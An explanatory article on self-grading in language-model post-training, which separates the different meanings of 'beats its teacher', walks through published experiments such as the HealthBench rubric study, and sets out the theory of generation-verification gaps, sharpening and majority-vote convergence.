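# What is measured when a self-graded model beats a stronger teacher

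## How a model can grade itself, and what beating a teacher means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions in several shorter stages, called post-training. In much of post-training, the model writes answers, something scores them, and a small adjustment to the model's parameters makes answers like the better-scored ones more likely. The scores can come from people, a file of known correct answers, or another language model, often a larger one.

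A model in training can also grade its own answers, which is called self-grading. This is cheap and can be done when no correct answers are available. Several research groups have reported self-graded models that outperform a larger model, or outperform the same model trained on a larger model's scores. These results are surprising because a model that cannot work out an answer seems badly placed to mark one. They can also mean quite different things, depending on which model did the scoring and when.

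### Student, training grader, test judge

The student is the model whose parameters change. The training grader is whatever scores the student's answers during training, which can be an answer key (a set of known correct answers), another model, or the student itself. The test judge is the model or procedure that scores the finished student on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. "Teacher" can mean either a model that supplied the student with answers, labels or scores, or a model that had no part in the training and serves only as a comparison. Much confusion comes from mixing up these two meanings.

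The experiment in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) includes all of these roles. The student is Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, which trains on 4,000 medical conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark. Each conversation comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, which draws on the work of practising physicians. The student grades its own answers during training. It checks an answer against each criterion separately (there are about eleven per conversation), adds up the points for the criteria met, and divides by the total positive points available. The test judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which applies rubrics of the same kind to answers on 1,000 harder conversations. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are teachers only in the loose sense, because their test scores are in the table for comparison but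 neither model took part in the training.

### One training step

Suppose the student is asked how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The correct answer is 24. The student's answers are partly random, so repeated attempts differ, and four attempts might end in 24, 22, 22 and 18. (An easy mistake is to leave out 1 and 360, which gives 22.) The training grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, which training pushes the student to raise. A grader with an answer key would give 1, 0, 0 and 0. The update then shifts the student towards the first attempt and away from the other three, and the training program moves on to the next question.

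Two update rules do most of this work. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, explains it as a comparison among several answers to a single question. For each answer the program computes an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

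With the rewards above, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every word-piece in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative advantage. A cap limits how far any one update can move the student, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

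If all the attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the formula makes every advantage zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the student then learns nothing from that question. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) makes the more general point that a reward selects among answers the student already produces. The grader ranks those answers but doesn't supply new ones. Training may still extend what the student can do, since a habit picked up on one question may carry over to another, and an answer that was rare at the start may become common enough to build on.

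The other common rule is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its raw material is the preference pair: one question, one preferred answer and one rejected answer. The size of the rewards drops out and only their order counts. For each pair the program computes a margin:

margin = β × [log(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))]

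Here p is the probability that the student now gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. The reference is normally the student as it was before this stage, and the constant β controls how far the student may move from it. Training widens the margin, so the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the student currently orders wrongly get more weight.

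DPO began as a method for learning from a fixed set of human preferences. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a self-grading loop. The student, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, writes four answers to each new question. The same model scores each answer out of five three times, and the program averages the three scores. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair, unless they tie. After a round of DPO on several thousand such pairs, the updated model writes and grades the answers for the next round.

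### Where the student's own scores come from

Yuan and colleagues used the most literal form of self-grading, which is to prompt the model as a judge. In this technique, called LLM-as-a-judge, a developer gives a language model grading instructions, a question and one or more answers, and takes the verdict from its reply. The sample prompt in Lambert contains two answers and instructions to give a short explanation, then choose A, B or a tie, ignoring the order and length of the answers. The prompt of Yuan and colleagues contains one answer and instructions to award up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The judge and the student don't have to be the same model, which is why LLM-as-a-judge is used in both training and testing. When they are the same, the grader can be a frozen copy of the student from before training, or it can be the current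 student, in which case the grading standard may shift with every update.

Majority voting needs no grading prompt. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the student answers each question 64 times. The most frequent final answer becomes a provisional label, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. For the four attempts at the divisor question, the vote picks 22, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1. The vote therefore pushes the student towards the mistaken 22 and away from 24, the answer that the answer key favoured on the same attempts. The method assumes that agreement among a model's samples goes together with correctness, as *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) openly states. It also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters,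 so it is hard to use for essays.

The remaining source is the model's own confidence. At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word-piece, and the training program can compute a reward from these probabilities alone. He et al. collect several formulas for doing so. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities at each position are from uniform, then averages this over the answer. Negative entropy also rises as the probability concentrates on a few options. A third formula uses the probability of the whole answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) notes that certainty can be measured from a single answer, whereas voting needs several. None of these formulas depends on whether the answer is correct, so a confident error earns as much reward as an equally confident correct answer. The method therefore helps only to the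 extent that the model is more often confident when it is right.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, observes that many self-grading methods keep a supervised start, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed. The loop of Yuan and colleagues, for example, starts from 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The researchers kept a grading example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had. A separate fixed model writes the new questions, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compares saved versions of the student to help decide when to stop training. The paper reports all of this and none of it is improper, but it complicates any claim that the student improved using only its own judgments.

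### Three claims under one headline

"Self-graded model beats its teacher" can stand for any of the following:

- (a) The finished student outscores a larger model on a test.
- (b) Self-grading yields a better student than grading by a stronger model.
- (c) The student is more accurate than the labels it learned from.

The claims are logically separate, and a single experiment can satisfy one while failing another. The scores in this table are invented:

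| Model | Score on the same test |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 40 |
| Larger model, as released | 55 |
| Student after self-grading | 60 |
| Same student, with the larger model as training grader | 66 |

Claim (a) holds here because the self-graded student scored 60 and the larger model scored 55. Claim (b) fails because the student would have scored even higher with the larger model as its grader. A paper that left out the last row could truthfully report (a), but most readers would conclude (b). It is also possible for (b) to hold when (a) fails. If the self-graded student had scored 50 and the student graded by the larger model had scored 47, self-grading would have been the better way to train, but the self-graded student would still have scored below the larger model.

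A model that scores 55 when it takes the test itself can still train a student to score 66, because grading an answer and producing one are different tasks.

Claim (a) is the easiest to test and probably the least informative. Testing it requires a trained student, a comparison model and a benchmark. The result does not show what the student gained from grading itself, and the two models may have had different training for the benchmark. In the HealthBench experiment, the researchers trained the student on 4,000 conversations from the same benchmark but used o3 and GPT-5 without further training.

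For claim (b), researchers have to train the student at least twice, from the same starting point, on the same questions and with the same update rule, changing only the grader. Yue and Vance did this with students of seven to eight billion parameters, graded by an answer key, by judge models of similar size, by the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or by the student's own vote. In the HealthBench experiment, the baseline's training grader is a frozen copy of the student, so the comparison shows whether the grader should change along with the student. It provides little evidence about whether a stronger grader would have done better.

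Testing claim (c) requires knowing how accurate the labels were, which the table does not show. If the student's majority votes had been right on 62 per cent of the same questions, a student scoring 60 would fail (c) as well as (b). When the labels come from a weaker model, researchers call success on (c) weak-to-strong generalization. When they come from the student itself, the comparison is harder to interpret. Zuo and colleagues compare the trained student with the majority vote of the untrained one, which is a reasonable yardstick. But their method takes new votes during training, so the labels can improve. A student could therefore beat the original vote and still be no better than the last labels it learned from.

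### What else could explain the result

Suppose that a self-graded student really does come out ahead, on whichever of the three claims. There are at least six explanations:

- The student has a new ability, and now solves problems that it would not have solved before in any reasonable number of attempts.
- Training has concentrated probability on answers that the student already favoured, so that one attempt now does what once took many; this is sharpening.
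- Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, as anyone knows who has filled in a crossword, and a student that checks better than it writes can learn from its own verdicts.
- Outside information came in with the feedback, for instance through a physician's rubric or human examples of good grading.
- The measurements are off, either because the training data contained test questions or answers (contamination) or because the untrained student got a worse score than it deserved, perhaps for putting correct answers in a format that the scoring program did not recognise.
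- The test judge is at fault: it favours a style or length that training happened to encourage, or it shares the student's errors and accepts the same wrong answers.

People who work on the methods already know about several of these. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a paper on majority-vote rewards, mentions contamination and sharpening in its survey of earlier work, along with "spurious" rewards, which have no real connection to correctness.

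More than one of these explanations can apply at once. In the invented table, the student's 20-point gain could come partly from format, partly from steadier use of abilities it already had, and partly from the judge's bias toward long answers. The explanations also don't undermine the three claims equally. An unfairly low starting score exaggerates the student's improvement, but it cannot by itself put the student ahead of the larger model, and it largely cancels out in a test of (b), where both students start from the same place. A bias toward long answers is harder to remove. It can change the result for (a), and also for (b) if training with one of the two graders happened to make the student's answers longer.

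## The published results in which self-grading came out ahead

The most striking headline result among the published cases comes from the HealthBench experiment of Ye and colleagues. An open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on marks it gave itself, outscored GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the paper appeared in September 2025. This is an example of claim (a), that a finished student outscores a larger model. Other papers come closer to claim (b), that self-grading trains a student better than a stronger grader would, but the evidence for it is thin.

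### A medical model that outscored GPT-5

For each training question the student writes four answers. Some of the physicians' criteria describe errors and carry negative points, so the reward formula needs a floor:

reward = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points, limited to the range 0 to 1

The paper prints three criteria for grading answers to a user who asks, in French, how often to have a tetanus booster. An answer gains 8 points for asking where the user lives, loses 6 for giving the five-year rule for wounds without naming the country where it applies, and loses 8 for recommending a booster every three to five years. If these were the whole rubric, an answer that asked about location and made neither mistake would score 8 ÷ 8 = 1. The untrained model's answer did not ask and made the first mistake, so its score of −6 ÷ 8 would be raised to 0. The trained model's answer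 asked and, by the paper's marking, made neither mistake, so it would score 1.

Ye and colleagues first used a frozen copy of the student as the training grader. This was slow because each answer needs about eleven verdicts, and the grader required a second set of 32 GPUs. They then had the current student grade on the same GPUs that trained it, which shortened each training step by a quarter to a third. GPT-4.1 scored the finished students on HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's set of harder conversations. In the table, "temperature" controls how random a model's sampled text is.

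| Model | Training grader | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | none | 0.147 |
| OpenAI o3, as released | none in this experiment | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | frozen copy of itself | 0.446 |
| GPT-5, as released | none in this experiment | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-32B | current student, grading temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-32B | current student, grading temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |

The frozen grader is still a copy of the student, so the 0.446 run is self-grading too. It accounts for about 85 per cent of the total gain. Letting the grader change along with the student added another 0.040 to 0.054. Some of that may be luck, because the two runs that differ only in grading temperature ended 0.014 apart, even though Ye and colleagues had found that temperature makes almost no difference to how well Qwen3-32B grades. The paper gives one score per setting, without error margins.

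The lead over GPT-5 is 0.024 or 0.038, depending on the run, and the student with the frozen grader scored below GPT-5. GPT-5's score has an asterisk and a link to OpenAI's launch announcement, so it is apparently OpenAI's own figure rather than a new run under the same conditions.

### How well the student graded

HealthBench includes a separate test for graders, which compares a model's verdicts on individual criteria with those of physicians. It uses macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common one. The student, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.670, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, the best result among the models that Ye and colleagues tried. The student was therefore only slightly worse than GPT-4.1 at grading, even though its own answers scored poorly when GPT-4.1 graded them.

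The student's grading also held up during training. It scored 0.675 on the same test after the run with the frozen grader. Grading may not hold up in every case. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software agent compares pairs of its own successful attempts at a programming task. The agent's agreement with a separate model, Kimi K2.5, was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 and declined somewhat late in training, though the agent kept improving.

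More recent models have narrowed the difference in rubric grading. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested graders against physicians' verdicts on 997 items. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.851, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850. Agreement between physicians was 0.756 on the 911 items they shared. The items and the exact measure differ from those of Ye and colleagues, so the scores are not comparable with theirs. When somebody has broken a question down into narrow criteria, a larger model may be little better as a grader than a smaller one.

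Qwen3-32B was also a generous grader. It gave the untrained model's answers an average of 0.288, compared with 0.250 from Kimi K2 and 0.147 from GPT-4.1. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all four answers in a group leaves every advantage unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Generosity is a problem when it is uneven, for example if the grader misses more errors in long answers than in short ones.

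The choice of judge matters more for interpreting the final scores. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, used three judges to score HealthBench answers. The absolute scores changed with the judge, but the released models kept the same order. Ye and colleagues also saw similar trends with other judges during the frozen-grader run. The order of models is therefore more believable than a figure like 0.500, although here the only evidence for ranking the student above GPT-5 is GPT-4.1's scores.

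The answers changed in ways users might not welcome. They grew until they reached the length limit of 6,144 word-pieces, and scores kept rising after that. Completeness and attention to context improved, but communication quality got worse. The trained model's answer to the short tetanus question has fifteen numbered sections, several of which repeat the same advice.

### What GPT-4.1 and the physicians contributed

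Ye and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in some of the training, but not to grade the student's new answers. They had 1,000 stored GPT-4.1 verdicts from earlier evaluations, each on whether an answer met a given criterion. They added these to the training data as an extra task and rewarded the student for giving the same verdict. With this addition, the smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 0.354 to 0.380 on HealthBench Hard, with Qwen3-32B as the test judge, but Qwen3-32B got worse when trained the same way.

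The paper's explanation is that the 32B model already graded well enough and that the extra task interfered with the main one. That seems plausible, since training only on the stored verdicts improved the 32B model's grading from 0.670 to 0.684. But claim (b) remains untested here because GPT-4.1 never graded the student's new answers.

The physicians' contribution is easier to see in one of the tetanus criteria, which comes with a note explaining that the five-year rule holds in France but not in Canada or the United States. A grader given that note doesn't need to know the fact already and only has to check whether the answer names a country. "Self-grading" accurately describes who applied the rubric, but the knowledge in the rubric came from outside the model, which makes the process closer to marking with an answer key than marking from memory.

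In one side experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced the physicians' material with 4,000 synthetic conversations and rubrics. Training still helped, but the student scored lower than the one trained with the frozen grader and the original data. In another, they tried to pass on the benchmark's expertise more directly by training the student to imitate HealthBench's ideal answers. With Kimi K2 as judge and the student's step-by-step reasoning switched off, its score fell from 0.199 to almost zero. The rubrics evidently conveyed the expertise much better than the ideal answers did.

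Ye and colleagues attribute the weaker synthetic result to data quality, but a difference in style would explain it equally well. The training and test conversations come from one benchmark, with criteria in one style, so a student can learn what HealthBench rubrics generally reward, such as asking where the user lives. Synthetic data may teach that style less exactly. Learning it isn't cheating, and some of it is good medical practice, but o3 and GPT-5 had no such preparation in this experiment. Ye and colleagues also tested the student only on HealthBench, which they acknowledge as their main limitation.

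### The earlier headlines

Yuan and colleagues reported a similar result for their self-rewarding loop in 2024. They tested the student on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The student won 9.94 per cent of the comparisons before any self-grading, 15.38 per cent after one round and 20.44 per cent after two. Its final score was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19), Gemini Pro (16.85) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76), but lower than that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (22.07).

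This is again claim (a), and it holds only for some of the larger models. None of the beaten models served as the training grader in a parallel run.

The paper also measures how often the student ranks two answers the same way people did. A version trained only on human-written answers matched people's rankings 65.1 per cent of the time. Adding the examples of grading, which the researchers had filtered by human rankings, raised this to 78.7 per cent. Two rounds of self-grading then raised it to 81.7 per cent. Self-grading improved the grader, but most of the improvement came from people's rankings.

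The average answer more than doubled in length between the first and last versions, and the researchers say this may also have affected the scores. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, which they take as a sign that the method mostly helps it use knowledge it already has. That would be what the previous section called sharpening. The researchers checked GPT-4's verdicts by judging answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. Their judgments supported the improvement over an earlier version of the student. They did not compare the student with GPT-4 or Claude 2, so the headline result rests only on GPT-4's verdicts.

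Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a student without explicit marks in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, starts from a set of questions with good answers. The student writes its own answer to each question, and an update much like DPO treats the dataset's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected. The updated student then writes new answers, and the procedure repeats. Strictly speaking, SPIN has no training grader, because the program ranks the two answers by their source.

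The student, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral-7B, improved its average on a leaderboard of six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. Chen and colleagues compared it with zephyr-7b-beta, which had started from the same point and was trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs of answers rated by GPT-4. The SPIN-trained student roughly matched zephyr-7b-beta after the first round and passed it after the second.

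This is better evidence than an AlpacaEval score in one respect, because the leaderboard checks answers against a key and so no judge's taste can favour the student. The common starting point also brings the comparison close to claim (b). But the two students were trained on different questions and answers, over different numbers of rounds, so the source of the preferences is only one of several differences between them.

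The source of SPIN's preferred answers also complicates the headline result. The paper calls them human, but they come from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models. The student learned to distinguish its own writing from a commercial model's and to write more like that model. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training converges only when the student's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. They acknowledge that this limits how good the student can get. SPIN may well get more out of those answers than ordinary imitation does, since further imitation of the same data added less than one point. But it does not show a student improving without a teacher, because the teacher's answers are in the data.

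### Against a separately trained grader

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares self-grading with a common industrial arrangement, in which developers train a separate model to grade and then freeze it. In URPO, one model both answers and grades, and it learns from three kinds of data. The first is mathematics and coding problems with answer keys. The second is open-ended instructions, for which the model writes eight answers and then scores them together in a single prompt. Each score becomes that answer's reward. The third is preference data, which consists of sets of answers whose correct ranking is already known.

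On the preference data the student practises grading, and its reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Three answers form three pairs. If the student orders two pairs correctly and one wrongly, τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. For the first 100 steps, the student receives only the preference data and the problems with answer keys, and self-grading begins after that.

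Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the URPO student scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o. The same starting model scored 42.24 when the most comparable separate grader marked its open-ended answers during training. On two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the URPO student led 16.46 to 12.08. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison from three other starting models, and the URPO student led on AlpacaEval each time. The AIME lead was less reliable. It amounts to two or three problems out of sixty, and with Qwen3-8B the separately graded model scored slightly higher, 22.50 to 21.25.

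URPO fits claim (b) only if "stronger model" means a grader with specialised training, because the separate grader was not a much more capable model. The students also differed in more than their graders, since the URPO student trained directly on the preference data, while the other student was affected by that data only through the grader's scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that learning to judge improved the URPO student's reasoning. If so, the gain may come from the additional training rather than from self-assigned rewards.

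The paper also claims that the student became a better judge than the specialised grader, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, a test of judging ability. The 85.15 comes from a version trained on preference data and reasoning problems, without self-graded instructions. That version scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval, and the paper's other headline score, 44.84 for answering, comes from a different version. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference data and kept the self-grading, the judging score fell to 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. They conclude that a base model needs outside preferences before it can grade itself reliably.

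### With less help from outside

Some later experiments use much less outside information. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) takes only the prompts from its datasets. The student, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers and compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A second reward trains the student's judging by favouring verdicts that agree with the overall ranking. This reward measures consistency, so a student whose preferences are consistently bad would earn it too.

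The student was compared with Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family. GPT-4o judged the summaries and stories, comparing each pair in both orders. The trained student's win rate against Qwen3-32B was 52.67 per cent on summaries, up from 37.33 before training, and 46.67 per cent on stories, up from 33.00. On AlpacaEval, the student had a higher raw win rate than Qwen3-32B (69.88 to 66.47 per cent) but a lower one after correcting for answer length (59.90 to 62.16). The paper fairly describes the result as "comparable".

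The paper also reports wins over GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter model. These wins are weak evidence for self-grading, because the untrained student already beat both models on summaries and stories.

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that the HealthBench experiment lacks. Their student, Qwen3.6-27B, is an agent that completes multi-step tasks in simulated apps. A judge writes criteria for each task after reading the student's attempts, marks every attempt against them, and identifies the steps responsible for each verdict. The training update then gives those steps more credit or blame. In one run the judge was GPT-5.4, and in another it was the student itself. Unit tests, small programs that check whether a task was completed, scored the trained students on the AppWorld benchmark. τ-bench tested whether the training carried over to customer-service tasks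 in banking.

| Training grader | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| The student | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Self-grading worked, but GPT-5.4 was the better grader on both AppWorld sets. Its advantage was larger on a stricter measure, the share of tasks the student completed in all three attempts. On the normal set, that share was 72.8% with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.5% with self-grading. On τ-bench, the self-graded student led by 0.7 points on 97 tasks, which is less than one task.

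The self-graded student also beat the student that learned from unit tests, but the two received different kinds of feedback. A unit test gives one pass or fail for the whole attempt, while the rubric method spreads credit over individual steps. The result therefore does not mean that the self-graded student's verdicts were more accurate than the tests.

In other direct comparisons, the outside grader also did better, or the difference was too small to favor either side. Yue and Vance's students scored 2.0 points higher on average with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as grader than with their own vote. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps revising the reward during training. The revisions added 10.3 points when a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter student was the only grader, and 10.9 points when a GPT model was the grader. *LLMs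 as a Jury* (2026) used a panel of other models instead of a single stronger one. Training on answers that matched the panel's consensus added 4.5 points on a mathematics test, compared with 1.5 for the student's own majority vote, though the two methods were about equal with a 7-billion-parameter student.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a student by shifting probability towards the complete answers that a scoring model ranks highest. With the student itself as scorer, the gain was 5.62 points larger than with a bigger model on one mathematics test and 1.63 points larger on another. The first difference is 1.5 standard errors and the second is within the noise. The paper gives a sensible reason to expect this result. A larger model's ranking reflects its own probabilities, so part of the training makes the student resemble the larger model instead of sharpening what the student already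 does. If that is right, the advantage is specific to methods that score by probability and would not extend to a judge that reads answers and marks them.

### What developers' own comparisons can establish

The table lists the main cases. None tests claim (c), because none compares the finished student's accuracy with the accuracy of the labels it learned from.

| Source | Training grader | Test judge | Outside information | Claim |
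|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Student | GPT-4.1 | Physicians' rubrics | (a) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Student | GPT-4 | Human answers and rankings | (a), for some models |
| Chen and colleagues | None; dataset answers always win | Answer keys | Answers from OpenAI models | Close to (b) |
| Lu and colleagues | Student, plus answer keys | GPT-4o and answer keys | Preference data and answer keys | (b), for a specialised grader |
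| Ou and colleagues | Student | GPT-4o on summaries and stories | Prompts | (a), on some measures |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Student | Unit tests on AppWorld | Training tasks | (b) fails on AppWorld |

In all of these cases, the people who invented a method also ran the comparison. That is normal, and there is no reason to doubt the scores, which are good evidence of how a particular student did on a particular test with a particular judge. They are weaker evidence of why, because developers make many choices that can favour one side without any intent to mislead, such as how long to tune each method, which saved version to report and what counts as a fair baseline. For instance, Ou and colleagues removed the human examples from Yuan and colleagues' method before comparing it with their own. This was reasonable, since they wanted a comparison without outside signals, but it also removed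 the material that had done most to make that method's grader competent.

Good design can reduce this problem. Gandhi and colleagues used the same training settings for all their Qwen3.6-27B runs and averaged over the last three saved versions, which makes a lucky pick less likely. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains one student with several rewards, including random ones, and tests the results on 500 mathematics problems with four attempts at each. The untrained student scored 72.2 per cent. Training with random rewards raised the score to 72.8, with a judge built on the same underlying model to 76.8, and with an answer key to 76.9. The random-reward run shows that more training alone does not explain the improvement.

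The paper also estimates the difference between the judge and the answer key at −0.10 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.75 to +1.50. Even after 2,000 attempts by each student, the judge could therefore be more than a point worse or better than the key. Many of the leads in this literature are not much larger than that, and most are reported without an interval. The HealthBench result has no random-reward run, which would show how much of the rise from 0.147 depends on the student's verdicts, and no run with GPT-4.1 as the training grader, which would test claim (b).

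## What theory says self-grading can add

Some of the gains in the published cases have an obvious outside source, such as physicians' rubrics or preference data. It is harder to explain how a student improves using only its own verdicts. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about the world. Filtering a model's answers and retraining the model on them is a form of processing, so it can't supply facts the model lacked.

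Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, resolve the puzzle by noting that a model can hold information that it has trouble producing. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take a computer a very long time, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. On this view, self-grading saves computation but adds no information. The student learns to readily produce answers that it could previously only recognise, or produce once in many attempts.

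### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give this idea an exact measure. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers by the true standard, such as the share that are correct. A grader g scores each answer, and a fixed rule turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1, gives a reweighted version of f. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

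gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

In self-grading, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a student gets a question right in 40 per cent of its attempts, and accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones when it grades them. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 64 per cent correct, so the gap is 24 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement and then averages over questions. Here it is 24 ÷ 60, or 0.4. The relative gap is useful because a model that already scores 99 per cent can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably hard to spot.

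For a single question, a little algebra turns the definition into

gap = covariance of weight and quality ÷ average weight

In the example, this is 0.12 ÷ 0.5 = 0.24. The covariance is zero if the student's answers are all equally good, because there are no better ones to select. It is also zero if the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, even if it accepts 90 per cent of both. Improvement therefore requires answers that vary in quality and a grader that accepts right ones more often than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, the gap is negative and training on its judgments makes the student worse.

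Song and colleagues also require the training update to reproduce the reweighted distribution faithfully. If the update loses at most ε in quality, the student improves by at least the gap minus ε. They prefer to measure the gap before training, because a trained student can also beat the filtered answers for reasons unrelated to the filter. If the student in the example scored 70 per cent after training, the filter would account for 24 points of the rise and something else for the other 6. They mention changes in format and length as possible causes. They allow that practice on easy problems might also improve performance on harder ones, but in their experiments they saw only the format effect.

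Claim (b) is that self-grading trains a student better than a stronger grader would. Under the same definition, and leaving the update aside, this means that gap(f, f) is larger than gap(f, g) for a stronger model g. A high test score for g doesn't settle this, because gap(f, g) depends on how well g separates this student's right answers from its wrong ones. Only experiments can show how large the two gaps are.

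### Sharpening towards the likeliest response

Huang and colleagues study sharpening, in which a student trains towards the answers it rates highest. They allow many kinds of rating, including majority votes and the verdicts of a prompted judge, but they prove their theorems for the simplest, the log probability that the untrained model gives to a complete response.

A model may need training to give its own most likely response because it writes one word-piece at a time. Suppose it begins an answer with A 60 per cent of the time and then chooses between two equally likely continuations. The other 40 per cent of the time, it begins with B and always continues in the same way. Choosing the most likely word-piece at each step leads through A to a response with probability 0.30, but the most likely complete response starts with B and has probability 0.40. Scoring an existing response is easy,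 but finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none exists. Huang and colleagues prove that choosing the most likely word-piece at each step is certain to find a response that has more than half the probability, so training only needs to raise the student's probability for that response above one half.

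Their basic method draws N responses to each question, keeps the one the model finds most probable, and trains the student to imitate it. How much sampling this takes depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of [1 ÷ probability of the likeliest response]

If the most likely response has a probability of one in a hundred on every question, C is 100. A student counts as sharpened if it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the most likely response for all but a share ε of questions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples sufficient for sharpening is proportional to C ÷ (δε²), so halving ε quadruples it. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that draws a fixed number of responses per question needs a number of samples that grows with C. A reinforcement-learning method that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid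 the dependence on C if the family of models has a suitable structure and the most likely response is clearly more likely than any other. This method still searches for the response that is most likely under the original model.

These theorems guarantee that the student reaches its likeliest response, but not that this response is correct. The hope that it will be a good one rests on observation. In Huang and colleagues' tests, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones for every pairing of model and task. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses always beat ordinary sampling, though it did not always beat taking the likeliest word-piece at each step. It could also backfire, because some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide, and in other cases the rule favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning.

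### What majority voting converges to

A majority vote ignores wording and counts final answers, so an answer can win by being the end point of many different texts, each of them improbable. He and colleagues worked out where training on such votes leads. They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which is to choose the new model that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the old model)

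The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's responses. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. This requires the quantity reward − β × log(new ÷ old) to be the same for every response, and rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

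where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With majority-vote rewards of 1 and 0, the update multiplies the probability of responses that end in the most frequent answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

p′ = p × e^(1/β) ÷ [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

Each full update multiplies the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by e^(1/β). The probabilities of all other answers shrink by a common factor, even if one of those answers is correct. With repeated updates, p approaches 1, and in the limit the student always gives the answer it gave most often before training. Once p is close to 1, each full update multiplies the total probability of the other answers by about e^(−1/β), or 0.37 when β is 1.

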